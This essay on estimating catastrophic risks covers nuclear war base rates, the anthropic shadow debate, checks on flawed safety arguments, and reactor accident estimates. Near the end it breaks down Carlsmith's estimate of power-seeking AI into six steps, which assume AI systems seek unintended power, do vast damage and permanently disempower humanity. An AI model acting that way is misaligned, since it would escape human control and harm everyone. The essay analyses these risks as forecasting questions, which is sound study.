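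Clauset's test included the "long peace" since the Second World War. He counted a war as large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths. A large war began every 6.2 years on average between 1823 and 1939, and every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. This slowdown could be due to chance. When he simulated histories in which nothing had changed, 62% of them contained a period at least as long as 1940–2003 with as few large wars or fewer.

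Long lulls between large events are normal when event sizes follow a power law. Clauset imagines that Americans' heights follow a power law with the same average as now. One person would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would stand 17 centimetres tall. Anyone walking along a line of these people would pass many tiny ones between giants, and could easily conclude that the giants had died out.

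According to Clauset, the postwar pattern would have to continue for about 100 years after 2003 before it became statistically distinguishable from chance. Even with no large wars, it would become distinguishable only a few decades sooner. In Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he put the wait at 100 to 140 years, adding that a model with information about who fights, where and why might shorten it. The risk could therefore have changed moderately without the change being detectable in the data, although a dramatic change would probably be visible.

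There are good reasons to think the risk of nuclear war has changed a lot. The world's stockpile has fallen by more than 80% from its Cold War peak, the number of nuclear-armed states has grown, and relations between Washington and Moscow have improved and then worsened. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a follow-up to an earlier report, tells analysts to model these changes because the risks "are not static".

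Once the annual risk can vary, the quiet record constrains only its total. If the risk in year *t* is *p*ₜ and each *p*ₜ is small, the chance of no war is approximately

exp(−(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)).

A steady risk of 1% a year gives a 44% chance of 81 years without a catastrophe. So does a risk of 2% a year for the first 40 years and 0.02% for the next 41. The current risk in the second case is a fiftieth of that in the first, yet the record since 1945 fits both equally well. The problem is more obvious with AI, because a year without a catastrophe from today's systems hardly tests the systems that people worry about.

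### Which past cases to count

A forecaster who wants a base rate must first pick a *reference class*, the group of past cases from which to take it. Nuclear weapons have existed in 82 calendar years, counting 1945 and 2026, and they were used in war in one of those years, a rate of 1.2% a year. If the forecaster leaves out 1945 because only one country had the bomb, the rate is zero. The forecaster could instead count wars as deadly as the Second World War, which Clauset estimates at one every 161 years, or 0.6% a year, but most of the wars behind that estimate took place before there were nuclear weapons to deter wars or make them worse.

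Forecasters can choose different reference classes without making a mistake in arithmetic. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that the reference class problem affects versions of all the leading interpretations of probability, not only the view that probabilities are frequencies. A forecaster who never mentions a base rate still has to decide which similarities between past and future matter.

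The choice of units can matter as much as the choice of cases. Spagat and van Weezel, in *On the decline of war*, measure a war's size by battle deaths per 100,000 people in the world, because they want to know how likely a random person is to be killed. Clauset uses absolute deaths and objects that dividing by population nearly always creates an apparent decline, since the population has grown so much. He also sees little evidence that the size of wars rises in proportion to population. Both measures are reasonable for different questions.

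Researchers also disagree about when the pattern of war changed, if it did. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists 1950 and 1965 among the candidates for wars between states. Studies of a broader sample, including one by Spagat and van Weezel, point to around 1950. Other candidates are the 1830s, 1910 and 1994. While it remains disputed whether 1945 began a new era for war, forecasters are unlikely to agree on which earlier years to count.

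AI has no comparable history. According to titotal, a trend fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would apply only to current technology.

### Warnings that change the outcome

A good forecast can prompt action that makes it wrong. In the 1980s, scientists published the first analyses showing that nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter" and disrupt the world's food production. According to the National Academies, Mikhail Gorbachev said these findings informed his work on arms reductions. Suppose someone in 1983 had given a 20% chance of nuclear war by 2000, and the warning led governments to cut the risk to 2%. If no war then occurred, the outcome would favour a rival who had said 2% all along by 0.98/0.8, or about 1.2 to 1, even though the rival was right only because governments acted on the first forecast.

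Sometimes no forecast can be right, because people's response to it changes the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a simplified Covid outbreak. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, and many cases occur only if they don't impose it. A forecast of 80% therefore leads to few cases, and a forecast of 20% leads to many.

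Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving two forecasts, one for each policy. A forecast of "many cases without distancing, few with it" remains true whatever officials do. But officials adopt only one of the two policies, so nobody can check the forecast for the other. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy's blockade raised the risk of war, but the National Academies note that leaving the Soviet missiles in Cuba might have led to an even greater risk later. Nobody can observe what would have happened if he had left them there.

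Boeken and colleagues also prove that the usual proper scoring rules generally fail to reward correct forecasts in this setting, even when forecasters give a separate forecast for each policy. Because the forecasts influence which policy officials choose, a forecaster may gain by steering them towards the policy whose outcome is easier to predict. Some scoring methods avoid this under extra conditions, but they still need outcomes to score.

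### What near misses can add

Wars are rare, but false alarms and accidents are more common, so they might provide the missing trials. For one route to war, an analyst could write

annual chance of war = near misses per year × chance that a near miss leads to war.

Suppose there have been ten comparable near misses and none led to war. This record favours a 1% chance of escalation per near miss over a 10% chance by (0.99/0.9)¹⁰, or about 2.6 to 1. Ten years without war favour an annual risk of 0.1% over 1% by only about 1.1 to 1.

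It is hard to treat past false alarms as comparable trials. In January 2018, officials in Hawaii mistakenly announced a North Korean missile attack. The National Academies say the US government didn't overreact because other sensors showed no attack, the warning officers immediately admitted their mistake, and officials thought an attack on Hawaii was unlikely. All three safeguards would have been weaker if the same error had happened in North Korea. Its warning system has less redundancy, its officers might fear admitting a mistake, and Donald Trump's recent statements could have made an American attack seem likely. Hawaii's safe outcome is therefore weak evidence of how a false alarm in North Korea would end.

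Even the most serious near miss is weaker evidence about risk than it seems. Kennedy put the risk of war with the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis at between one-third and one-half. The peaceful outcome favours an estimate of 1% over his by between 1.5 and 2 to 1, which isn't enough to show he was wrong. A frightening incident, such as the American U-2 spy plane straying into Soviet airspace during the crisis, isn't enough to show he was right either. It would favour his estimate only if such incidents are more probable when the risk of war is high than when it is low. Two forecasters could agree on this in advance and use near misses as warning signs whose outcomes are known soon, but after the event one can cite the danger and the other the safeguards that worked.

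Analysts also see only the incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, so some of the worst near misses may have left no public record. Some of the famous ones may never have been close to war. The National Academies follow-up says that anyone who updates an estimate on new information must allow for both false alarms and missed signals.

The engineer Martin Hellman proposed that scientific bodies estimate the failure rate of nuclear deterrence. According to Johns Hopkins APL, an American research laboratory, his proposal eventually led Congress to require the National Academies study. In its 2023 report, the study committee reviewed decades of methods and incidents, but wrote that the report "does not attempt to assess the magnitude" of the risks of nuclear war from current conflicts.

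Near misses can also change the risk that analysts want to measure. In the 1960s, several American aircraft carrying thermonuclear weapons crashed or dropped them by accident. In response, the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air at all times, and engineers made the weapons harder to detonate by mistake. An analyst who counts those accidents as trials is mostly measuring the danger of a system that no longer exists.

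## Whether our survival so far biases the record

Eighty-one years without nuclear war are evidence against the highest estimates of the risk, unless our survival biases the record. If a war had killed everyone in 1962, nobody would be here to examine that record. People who look back therefore always find that humanity survived, however dangerous the past was. An *observer selection effect* is a bias that arises because people can see evidence only where they exist to see it. If this effect distorts the record, past frequencies understate the risk of anything that could have wiped us out, and the error is largest for the deadliest events.

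### The anthropic shadow

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) calculated how large the error would be. The shadow is the set of past catastrophes that we could not have observed because they would have prevented our existence. Their example is an eruption like Toba's in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced the human population to about 1,000. Suppose an eruption of this size has a chance *P* = 0.5 of happening in any million years, and humanity has a chance *Q* = 0.1 of surviving it.

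Now imagine 100 planets like Earth. Over a million years, 50 of them have an eruption, and people survive on only 5 of those. The other 50 planets stay quiet. That leaves 55 planets with anyone to look back, and 5 of them, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. In general, survivors find a frequency of

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*),

which is 0.05/0.55 here. The true chance is 1/2, so survivors who trust the frequency seem to underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone.

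Our survival probably biases the record of a hazard if the hazard could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, its rate is uncertain, and scientists estimate that rate mainly from traces on Earth. Supervolcanoes fit this description well. Asteroids fit it less well, because astronomers can search for them with telescopes. A collision with a black hole hardly fits at all, because scientists estimate that risk from knowledge of nearby stars rather than Earth's history.

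In 1983 the physicists Hut and Rees argued that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon at far higher energies for 4.5 billion years without setting off a catastrophe. According to Ćirković and colleagues, this record should not reassure us, because anyone able to make the argument must be living on a planet that escaped such a catastrophe.

### Two ways round the bias

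Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence that our own survival would not bias. For some disasters, the other planets in the solar system provide it. None has collapsed into a black hole, and we would probably still be here to notice if one had. Other planets cannot provide such evidence about *vacuum decay*, a speculative collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, because it would spread at the speed of light and destroy us as soon as we could see it.

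For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation. If decay strikes a region of space about once every *τ* years, the chance that the region is still intact *t* years after the Big Bang is e^(−*t*/*τ*). They multiplied an estimate of how many habitable planets form at each date by this factor to get the formation dates that observers should expect to find for their own planets. More frequent decay should make those dates earlier.

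Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If *τ*, the average time before a catastrophe destroys or sterilizes a planet, were 2.5 billion years, only 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed so late, and if it were 1.1 billion years, only 0.1% would. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore put the rate of such catastrophes at no more than about one per billion years.

In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2005) objected that the factor e^(−*t*/*τ*) is wrong for most catastrophes, because an asteroid, for example, can't destroy a planet that hasn't formed yet. If asteroids strike at a constant rate, a late planet has the same chance as an early one of lasting until observers evolve, so we can't infer the rate from its formation date. The method is still sound for vacuum decay, a speculative event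 that would also stop new planets from forming. The extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper, which credits Kent with spotting loopholes, uses the formation date only for vacuum decay.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, asked how likely nature is to kill off our species in any given year. If the annual rate of extinction is a constant *μ*, the chance of lasting *t* years is e^(−*μt*). At a rate of 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, whereas at a rate of 1 in 100 million its survival would have been almost certain. The record therefore favours the lower rate by about a million to one. Counting older fossils gives tighter limits:

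| Survival record | Annual rate that the record counts against by 10 to 1 | By a million to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

A rate of 1 in 87,000 a year adds up to about 0.1% a century. The limits for the whole genus are less reliable, because several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years. The genus's survival is therefore weaker evidence about the risk to any one species.

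Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then checked whether a selection effect could have biased their limits. They supposed that early humans had to take some further step, such as developing language or writing, before anyone could study the record. In their simplest model, this step happens by chance at a constant rate. Even if it normally takes billions of years, the limits less than double.

The limits barely change because a high extinction rate leaves no time for slow development. Suppose species survive for 1,000 years on average but take a million years on average to develop observers. The few that develop observers will do so unusually early, after about 1,000 years, so their histories will be short. Observers whose species has survived 200,000 years are therefore still unlikely to face a high extinction rate.

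This protection fails if observers take a fixed time to appear. If every species needs exactly 200,000 years, every observer finds a record at least that long, and in this model a record of exactly 200,000 years is no evidence about the rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a fixed timetable implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about 1 in 500 million. Anyone who thinks humanity was that lucky should also allow some chance that observers could have appeared early. There is some archaeological evidence that they could have, since people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

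Other records depend less on our survival, and they are mostly consistent with the limits. The highest estimated extinction rate for mammals is 1.8 per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. That is well below both limits from 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, though above the limit of 1 in 870,000 for the genus. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years, and there have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years.

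Large volcanic eruptions are a difficult case because they may be frequent. By one estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen every 17,000 years. If each of them threatened extinction, humanity's survival would be remarkable. But human communities in South Africa thrived before and after Toba, and most other great apes show no population crash at the time. This evidence also makes *Q* = 0.1 look too pessimistic for an eruption of Toba's size.

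### Why the correction cancels

The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there was no bias to correct for. He imagines a long line of Earthlings, one in each generation. Before each generation there is a chance *P* of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with chance *Q*. Jack, the latest Earthling, knows *Q* but not *P*. He checks the geological record and finds that eruptions came before a fraction *f* of the generations, and that none ended life. Thomas says Jack should conclude that *P* is close to *f*, provided the record is long enough.

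The opposite view gets much of its appeal from cases like fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. Small fish slip through, so catching only big fish is no evidence that the pond lacks small ones. But suppose the angler knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in this pond. Then the size of the holes is good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though the net couldn't have caught one. The conclusion depends on everything the angler knows, and whether the catch could have been different doesn't settle the question.

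Thomas moves from the case of an ordinary coin to Jack's case in three steps. In the ordinary case, Jacob tosses a coin many times, gets heads 40% of the time and concludes that the chance of heads is about 40%.

Next, Jacob has a dog, Gemma, who has a known chance of barking whenever she sees heads, but she stays silent throughout. Because Jacob has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from her silence. If the chance that she stays silent at each head is *Q*, then the chance of no barks after *k* heads is *Q*ᵏ, whether the coin is fair or heavily biased. If he hadn't counted, her silence would have been evidence that there were few heads. In this analogy, heads are eruptions and barks are fatal eruptions.

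Thomas then imagines a parallel line of Martians who face no risk of extinction. One of them, Jill, lives at the same time as Jack. She studies Earth's record and finds the same eruptions, none of them fatal. A fatal eruption on Earth would not have prevented her existence, so she would see one in the record if it had happened. She should reason as Jacob does and conclude that *P* is close to *f*.

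The last step is to extend the argument from Jill to Jack. They can share all their knowledge of Earth and Mars, including the fact that both of them exist. Jack then knows only one thing that Jill doesn't, which is that he is Jack. Based on what they share, each of them must be either Jack or Jill, and the two possibilities are equally likely whatever the value of *P*. Learning that he is Jack therefore gives him no reason to change his estimate, so he can trust the frequency if Jill can.

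The factor of 5.5 is correct arithmetic, but it answers a different question. It starts with a known chance, *P* = 1/2, and gives the frequency that survivors will typically find, 1/11. Jack has to go the other way, from the frequency he has found to the unknown chance. Suppose his record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, *Q* is 0.1, and he is choosing between *P* = 1/11 and *P* = 1/2:

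| Evidence | Probability if *P* = 1/11 | Probability if *P* = 1/2 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| There is one eruption, given survival | 9.9% | 39% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 3.9% | 0.05% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

The argument for the shadow uses only the middle row, which shows that among survivors, a record with one eruption is more typical of a dangerous planet than of a safe one. It leaves out that a dangerous planet would probably have no survivors, because each period would carry a 45% chance of extinction. With both facts included, the evidence favours 1/11 by 72 to 1, the same ratio Jacob would get from one head in 11 tosses. Thomas compares the mistake to interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

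A clean record still doesn't show that the risk is zero. If every eruption is fatal, Jack will find none in his past, and an estimate of zero will probably be too low. Zero would probably also be too low an estimate of the chance of heads for a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford who discussed Thomas's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that someone who has never seen rain shouldn't put its chance at zero, but should lower their estimate as the dry spell continues. The same reasoning applies to catastrophes, including those that would have killed the forecaster.

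Thomas finds that both attempts to avoid the bias omit the same evidence. In their test for selection, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it as given that humanity had lasted long enough to produce observers, then asked what the rest of the record added. But lasting that long is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. Once Thomas includes it, the likelihood is again proportional to e^(−*μt*), even if observers need exactly 200,000 years to appear. The original limits therefore hold whether or not the timetable is that rigid.

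For vacuum decay, Thomas uses the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang directly. This gives an average interval of at least 4.5 billion years at the 95% level, compared with 2.5 billion from the planet-age method. By the same reasoning, Hut and Rees were justified in treating the Earth's survival as evidence that colliders are safe.

### What a defender of the shadow can answer

The comparison between Jacob and Jill is the weakest step, because an eruption can change how many people there are by ending the line of Earthlings, whereas Gemma's barking does not. This difference matters for *self-locating evidence*, which is evidence about who, where or when one is.

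Suppose Jacob knows only that he is a person, and that the world is equally likely to contain 10 people or 100. The chance that he is Jacob is 1 in 10 in the small world and 1 in 100 in the large one, so learning his name favours the small world by 10 to 1. If a coin toss decides the population size, Jacob can't give heads its known chance both before and after learning who he is. Thomas holds that Jacob should give heads its known chance in the normal situation, when he knows who he is, and thinks it would be unfortunate if ordinary reasoning about a coin depended on how many people its result would create.

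Other philosophers start from a general rule. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers in some reference class. Under the *self-indication assumption*, people should treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses that give them more chances to exist.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) explain in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that both rules have consequences many people reject. Self-indication favours heavily populated universes so strongly that someone who had spent their whole life in a cell could become nearly certain that the galaxy is full of life. Self-sampling leads to the *doomsday argument* that the human future is probably short. We are among roughly the first 50 billion humans, and a random human is more likely to come that early if the total number who will ever live is small.

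Trammell tried both rules on a small example. The annual risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10, and the world lasts at most three years. Somebody alive in the second year wants to know how likely it is that the risk is 1/2. Under self-indication the answer is 36%, the same as if the risk were of rain and the first year had been dry. Under self-sampling it is 40%, and the doomsday argument accounts for the extra four points. Under both rules, survival lowers the estimate from its initial 50%.

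*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, a blog post whose title abbreviates the self-sampling assumption, argues that surviving the Cold War is evidence of a lower extinction risk, contrary to the version of the anthropic shadow that people apply to that period. In that version, humanity could have destroyed itself in 99% of possible worlds, and anyone alive today would still have been born in one of the others. But if ours is the only inhabited planet, survival favours a 10% chance of extinction over a 99% chance by 90 to 1, because the chance of surviving is 90% in the first case and 1% in the second.

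The anthropic shadow is easier to defend if the universe is large. If there were a vast number of planets like the one in Trammell's example, all with the same risk, some people would reach the second year whether the risk was high or low. The self-sampling answer is then about 46%, so survival barely lowers the estimate. A defender of the shadow can therefore keep much of the effect by adopting self-sampling and assuming a large universe, but must then also accept the doomsday argument.

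The whole effect remains, and the estimate stays at 50%, only if people compare themselves solely with others who live at the same point in history. Everyone in that group has survived, so survival can't count as evidence. Trammell doesn't think anyone has argued for such a reference class. Brewer and colleagues find that the choice of class doesn't affect the conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. By that standard, a class of only people who live as late as we do is too small to answer how often worlds last this long.

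Burock (2025) goes further in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, arguing that the logic of selection is the same for any set of things, whether or not they are observers. This fits Thomas's view that a dog's silence and a planet's survival call for the same calculation.

Alexey Turchin and two anonymous co-authors offer the most determined defence, though they concede part of the objection. Suppose that disasters sterilise half of all Earth-like planets every 100 million years in one universe and every 200 million years in another. After 4.5 billion years, the safer universe has about 6 million times as many living planets, so we are more likely to be in it. They reply that even the safest kind of habitable planet may be dangerous, so our survival may still have taken some luck even if we are in the safer universe.

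That may be true, but we would need some independent reason to think that all habitable planets are dangerous, and a long quiet record doesn't give us one. Turchin and his co-authors also accept that the shadow would leave Earth with millions of years of expected life. They worry more about what they call anthropic fragility, in which a small human action sets off a natural catastrophe that is "long overdue". Their main example is runaway global warming.

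The claim that a catastrophe is overdue depends on the anthropic shadow, so if Thomas is right, that claim loses its support. A more modest worry doesn't depend on the shadow. The Earth's past climate is evidence about how it responds to changes that have already happened, but carbon dioxide may now be rising in a way that has no close precedent.

### Which risks have a long record

The dispute makes little difference to estimates of the risk of nuclear war. Suppose the chance of war is 1% a year and humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving one. Even if Ćirković and colleagues are right, the correction factor is (1 − 0.01 + 0.009)/0.9, or about 1.1. The bias is large only for events that humanity would almost certainly not survive, so it barely affects estimates of extreme catastrophe.

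Humanity's long record of survival is a useful check on estimates of extinction risk from natural causes, including causes nobody has identified yet. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that natural causes will wipe out humanity by 2100. That implies an annual risk of about 1 in 1,400, at which a species would have had about a 1 in 10⁶⁰ chance of lasting 200,000 years. The forecaster would need a very good reason to think that nature has recently become more dangerous.

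A forecaster might have reason to think the risk from natural disease has risen, because an infection that would once have killed off a single community can now travel round the world by plane. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of extinction from natural disease would require modern conditions to have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, and by 870 on their most optimistic limit. The record doesn't refute such an estimate, but a forecaster who makes it has to defend an increase of that size.

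None of these limits apply to dangers humanity created only recently. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, the science and technology of the last century produced nuclear weapons, and further breakthroughs can be expected to make more devastating weapons possible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate how far such risks could exceed natural ones. If a nuclear war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, Kennedy's odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis would put the extinction risk for 1962 at more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk, 1 in 14,000.

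Particle accelerators are a rare exception, because cosmic rays have produced similar collisions for billions of years, though the comparison is only as reliable as the physics that connects the two. Advanced AI has no such natural precedent. Capable AI systems have existed for only a few of humanity's 200,000 years, so our long survival is little evidence that AI is safe.

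## Checking how an estimate was built and whether it is consistent

Someone comparing estimates of AI risk can examine the reasoning behind each one, even with no outcomes to score them against and almost no history to consult. Physicists and engineers have more practice at this than AI researchers because they have argued for decades over calculations that make a disaster look almost impossible.

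### The chance that the argument is wrong

If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for a mistake. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* given *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* given not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

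Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 100 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The second term is then 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. The first term adds 1 in a billion, so the overall risk is about 10,000 times the report's figure.

A much lower calculated risk would barely change that answer. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a disaster. If 10⁻⁴⁰ replaces one in a billion and the chance of a flaw stays the same, the formula still gives 1 in 100,000.

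Nobody knows exactly how often such arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying. Some serious flaws never lead to a retraction, and many of the statistical errors presumably left the conclusions intact, so neither figure is quite the right one for the formula.

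It helps to look separately for mistakes in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, and in the arithmetic. Two calculations from the Los Alamos laboratory show why. In 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller reported on whether a nuclear explosion could start a fusion reaction in the air and burn up the whole atmosphere. They found that the burning region would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it, so the fire would die out. They gave no probability, and they called for more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. By then the United States had exploded several atomic bombs.

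Eight years later, scientists at the same laboratory badly underestimated the energy of a fusion explosion. They expected the Castle Bravo test of March 1954 to release the equivalent of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT, but it released 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and killed a Japanese fisherman. Both teams were expert and knew the stakes, so a reader could not have told from their credentials which calculation to trust.

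Safety reviews for particle colliders have a similar history. One fear was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York would produce *strangelets*, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The calculation had around 30 steps, and if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%.

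Ord and colleagues count that analysis as flawed because it ignored the selection effect that Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out after the collider had run for five years. If Thomas is right that survival needs no such correction, the mistake was in the correction. Either way, physicists and philosophers published at least one faulty argument about the collider's safety. But Tegmark and Bostrom's revised limit, less than one in a trillion a year, was lower than the original. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, which is why the chance of disaster given a flaw is the hardest number in the formula to estimate. Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea what it should be.

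A second argument can help if it doesn't depend on the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, both fail only one time in a million. Giddings and Mangano's 2008 review of the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have shown whether charged black holes were dangerous. If they did lose their charge, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left, or black holes like them would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The three arguments share some physics, so multiplying their chances of failure would understate the chance that all three fail.

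Ord and colleagues praised this review but didn't think it should settle the matter. With 6.5 billion people alive, keeping expected deaths below 1,000 requires a risk under about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the review had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. One objection is that this reasoning would forbid almost anything, even dropping a pencil. They reply that nobody has a plausible mechanism by which dropping a pencil destroys the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. That is reasonable for pencils, but in hard cases someone still has to judge which mechanisms are plausible.

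The formula matters most for very low estimates of AI risk. Suppose a sceptic relies on one argument to put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.12%. If the argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 5% in that case, the overall estimate should be about 0.6%, unless the sceptic has already allowed for this. The same reasoning lowers an estimate of 99.9%. It gives no general reason to raise or lower an estimate of 10% or 20%, because the risk could be either higher or lower if the argument is flawed.

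### Reactor accidents, where events tested the calculation

In 1975 a team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen published the Reactor Safety Study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The team used *fault trees*, diagrams that trace a system's failure back to failures of its parts, and combined the probabilities of those failures. It estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

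By March 2011 the world's power reactors had run for a combined total of about 14,500 years and had three major meltdown accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the study's rate applied to all of these reactors, the expected number of accidents would be 0.7, and the chance of three or more would be about 4%. Exactly three accidents would be about 7 times as likely at a rate of 1 per 5,000 reactor-years as at the study's rate.

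But Rasmussen's team studied American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. Leaving that accident out reduces the odds to less than 2 to 1. Counting reactors instead of accidents raises them, because three cores melted at Fukushima after one tsunami cut the power to all of them. Multiplying the chances of three separate meltdowns would have given a far smaller number than the chance of one large wave.

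In 1978, before any of these accidents, a review panel concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. But the team had correctly identified small leaks and human error as major dangers, and both contributed to Three Mile Island in 1979. Checking the reasoning revealed a real weakness in advance, though it couldn't supply the correct rate, which is still open to argument even after 14,500 reactor-years.

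### Multiplying the steps to an AI catastrophe

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) contains the best-known estimate of AI risk that readers can audit in this way. Carlsmith wrote the report for the funder Open Philanthropy and first released it as a draft in 2021. He asked how likely it is that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seeking power that nobody meant them to have. He split the question into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones had happened. The outer columns of the table show what happens if every probability is ten percentage points lower or higher, with the last step capped at 100%.

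| Step | Ten points lower | Carlsmith, 2021 | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 30% | 40% | 50% |
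| Some of them seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **1.6%** | **5.1%** | **12.7%** |

Few people could defend a 40% chance against someone who said 30% or 50%, yet varying every step over a range that wide changes the final estimate eightfold. Carlsmith called his figure "highly-unstable" in the draft (quoted under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*), and by 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Adding about seven points to each step is enough to raise the estimate that far.

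The range would be narrower if the errors were independent, because some would cancel. If each step were equally likely to be ten points too high or too low, regardless of the others, the result would typically be off by about 2.3 points. But the errors probably aren't independent. Someone who underestimates how hard it is to control AI will tend to give figures that are too low for the third, fourth and fifth steps. If the left and right columns were equally likely to be correct, the overall risk would be their average, about 7%, so multiplying the middle estimates would give too low a figure.

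Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that multiplying steps is also biased for psychological reasons, a mistake he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. An author can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, since even ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%. People are reluctant to give any step a probability as high as 99%, and they forget to assume that the earlier steps happened. Carlsmith's fifth step, for example, is conditional on AI systems having already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power. In that world, people would presumably be worse at controlling AI than most readers imagine, although the damage might have frightened governments into acting.

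The steps can also leave out other ways of reaching the same outcome. Carlsmith's 5% covers only "scenarios in which (1)-(6) are true", so it excludes, for instance, a catastrophe that people cause by using obedient AI as a weapon. That is a good reason not to treat his figure as the total risk from AI, but it doesn't make the figure wrong for the question he asked.

Defenders of this approach can point to the opposite bias. Psychologists have found that people often rate a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts, so an alarming scenario with six steps may seem more probable than it should until someone puts a number on each step. The steps also show where two people disagree, which totals of 5% and 50% alone don't. One way to test for bias is to divide the question differently and see whether the answer changes. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches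 Carlsmith's premises to a slightly different set of claims, in which an AI system's awareness of its situation is a separate precondition. If someone's total falls every time they add a step like that, they are probably not raising the later probabilities enough.

### Rating the method

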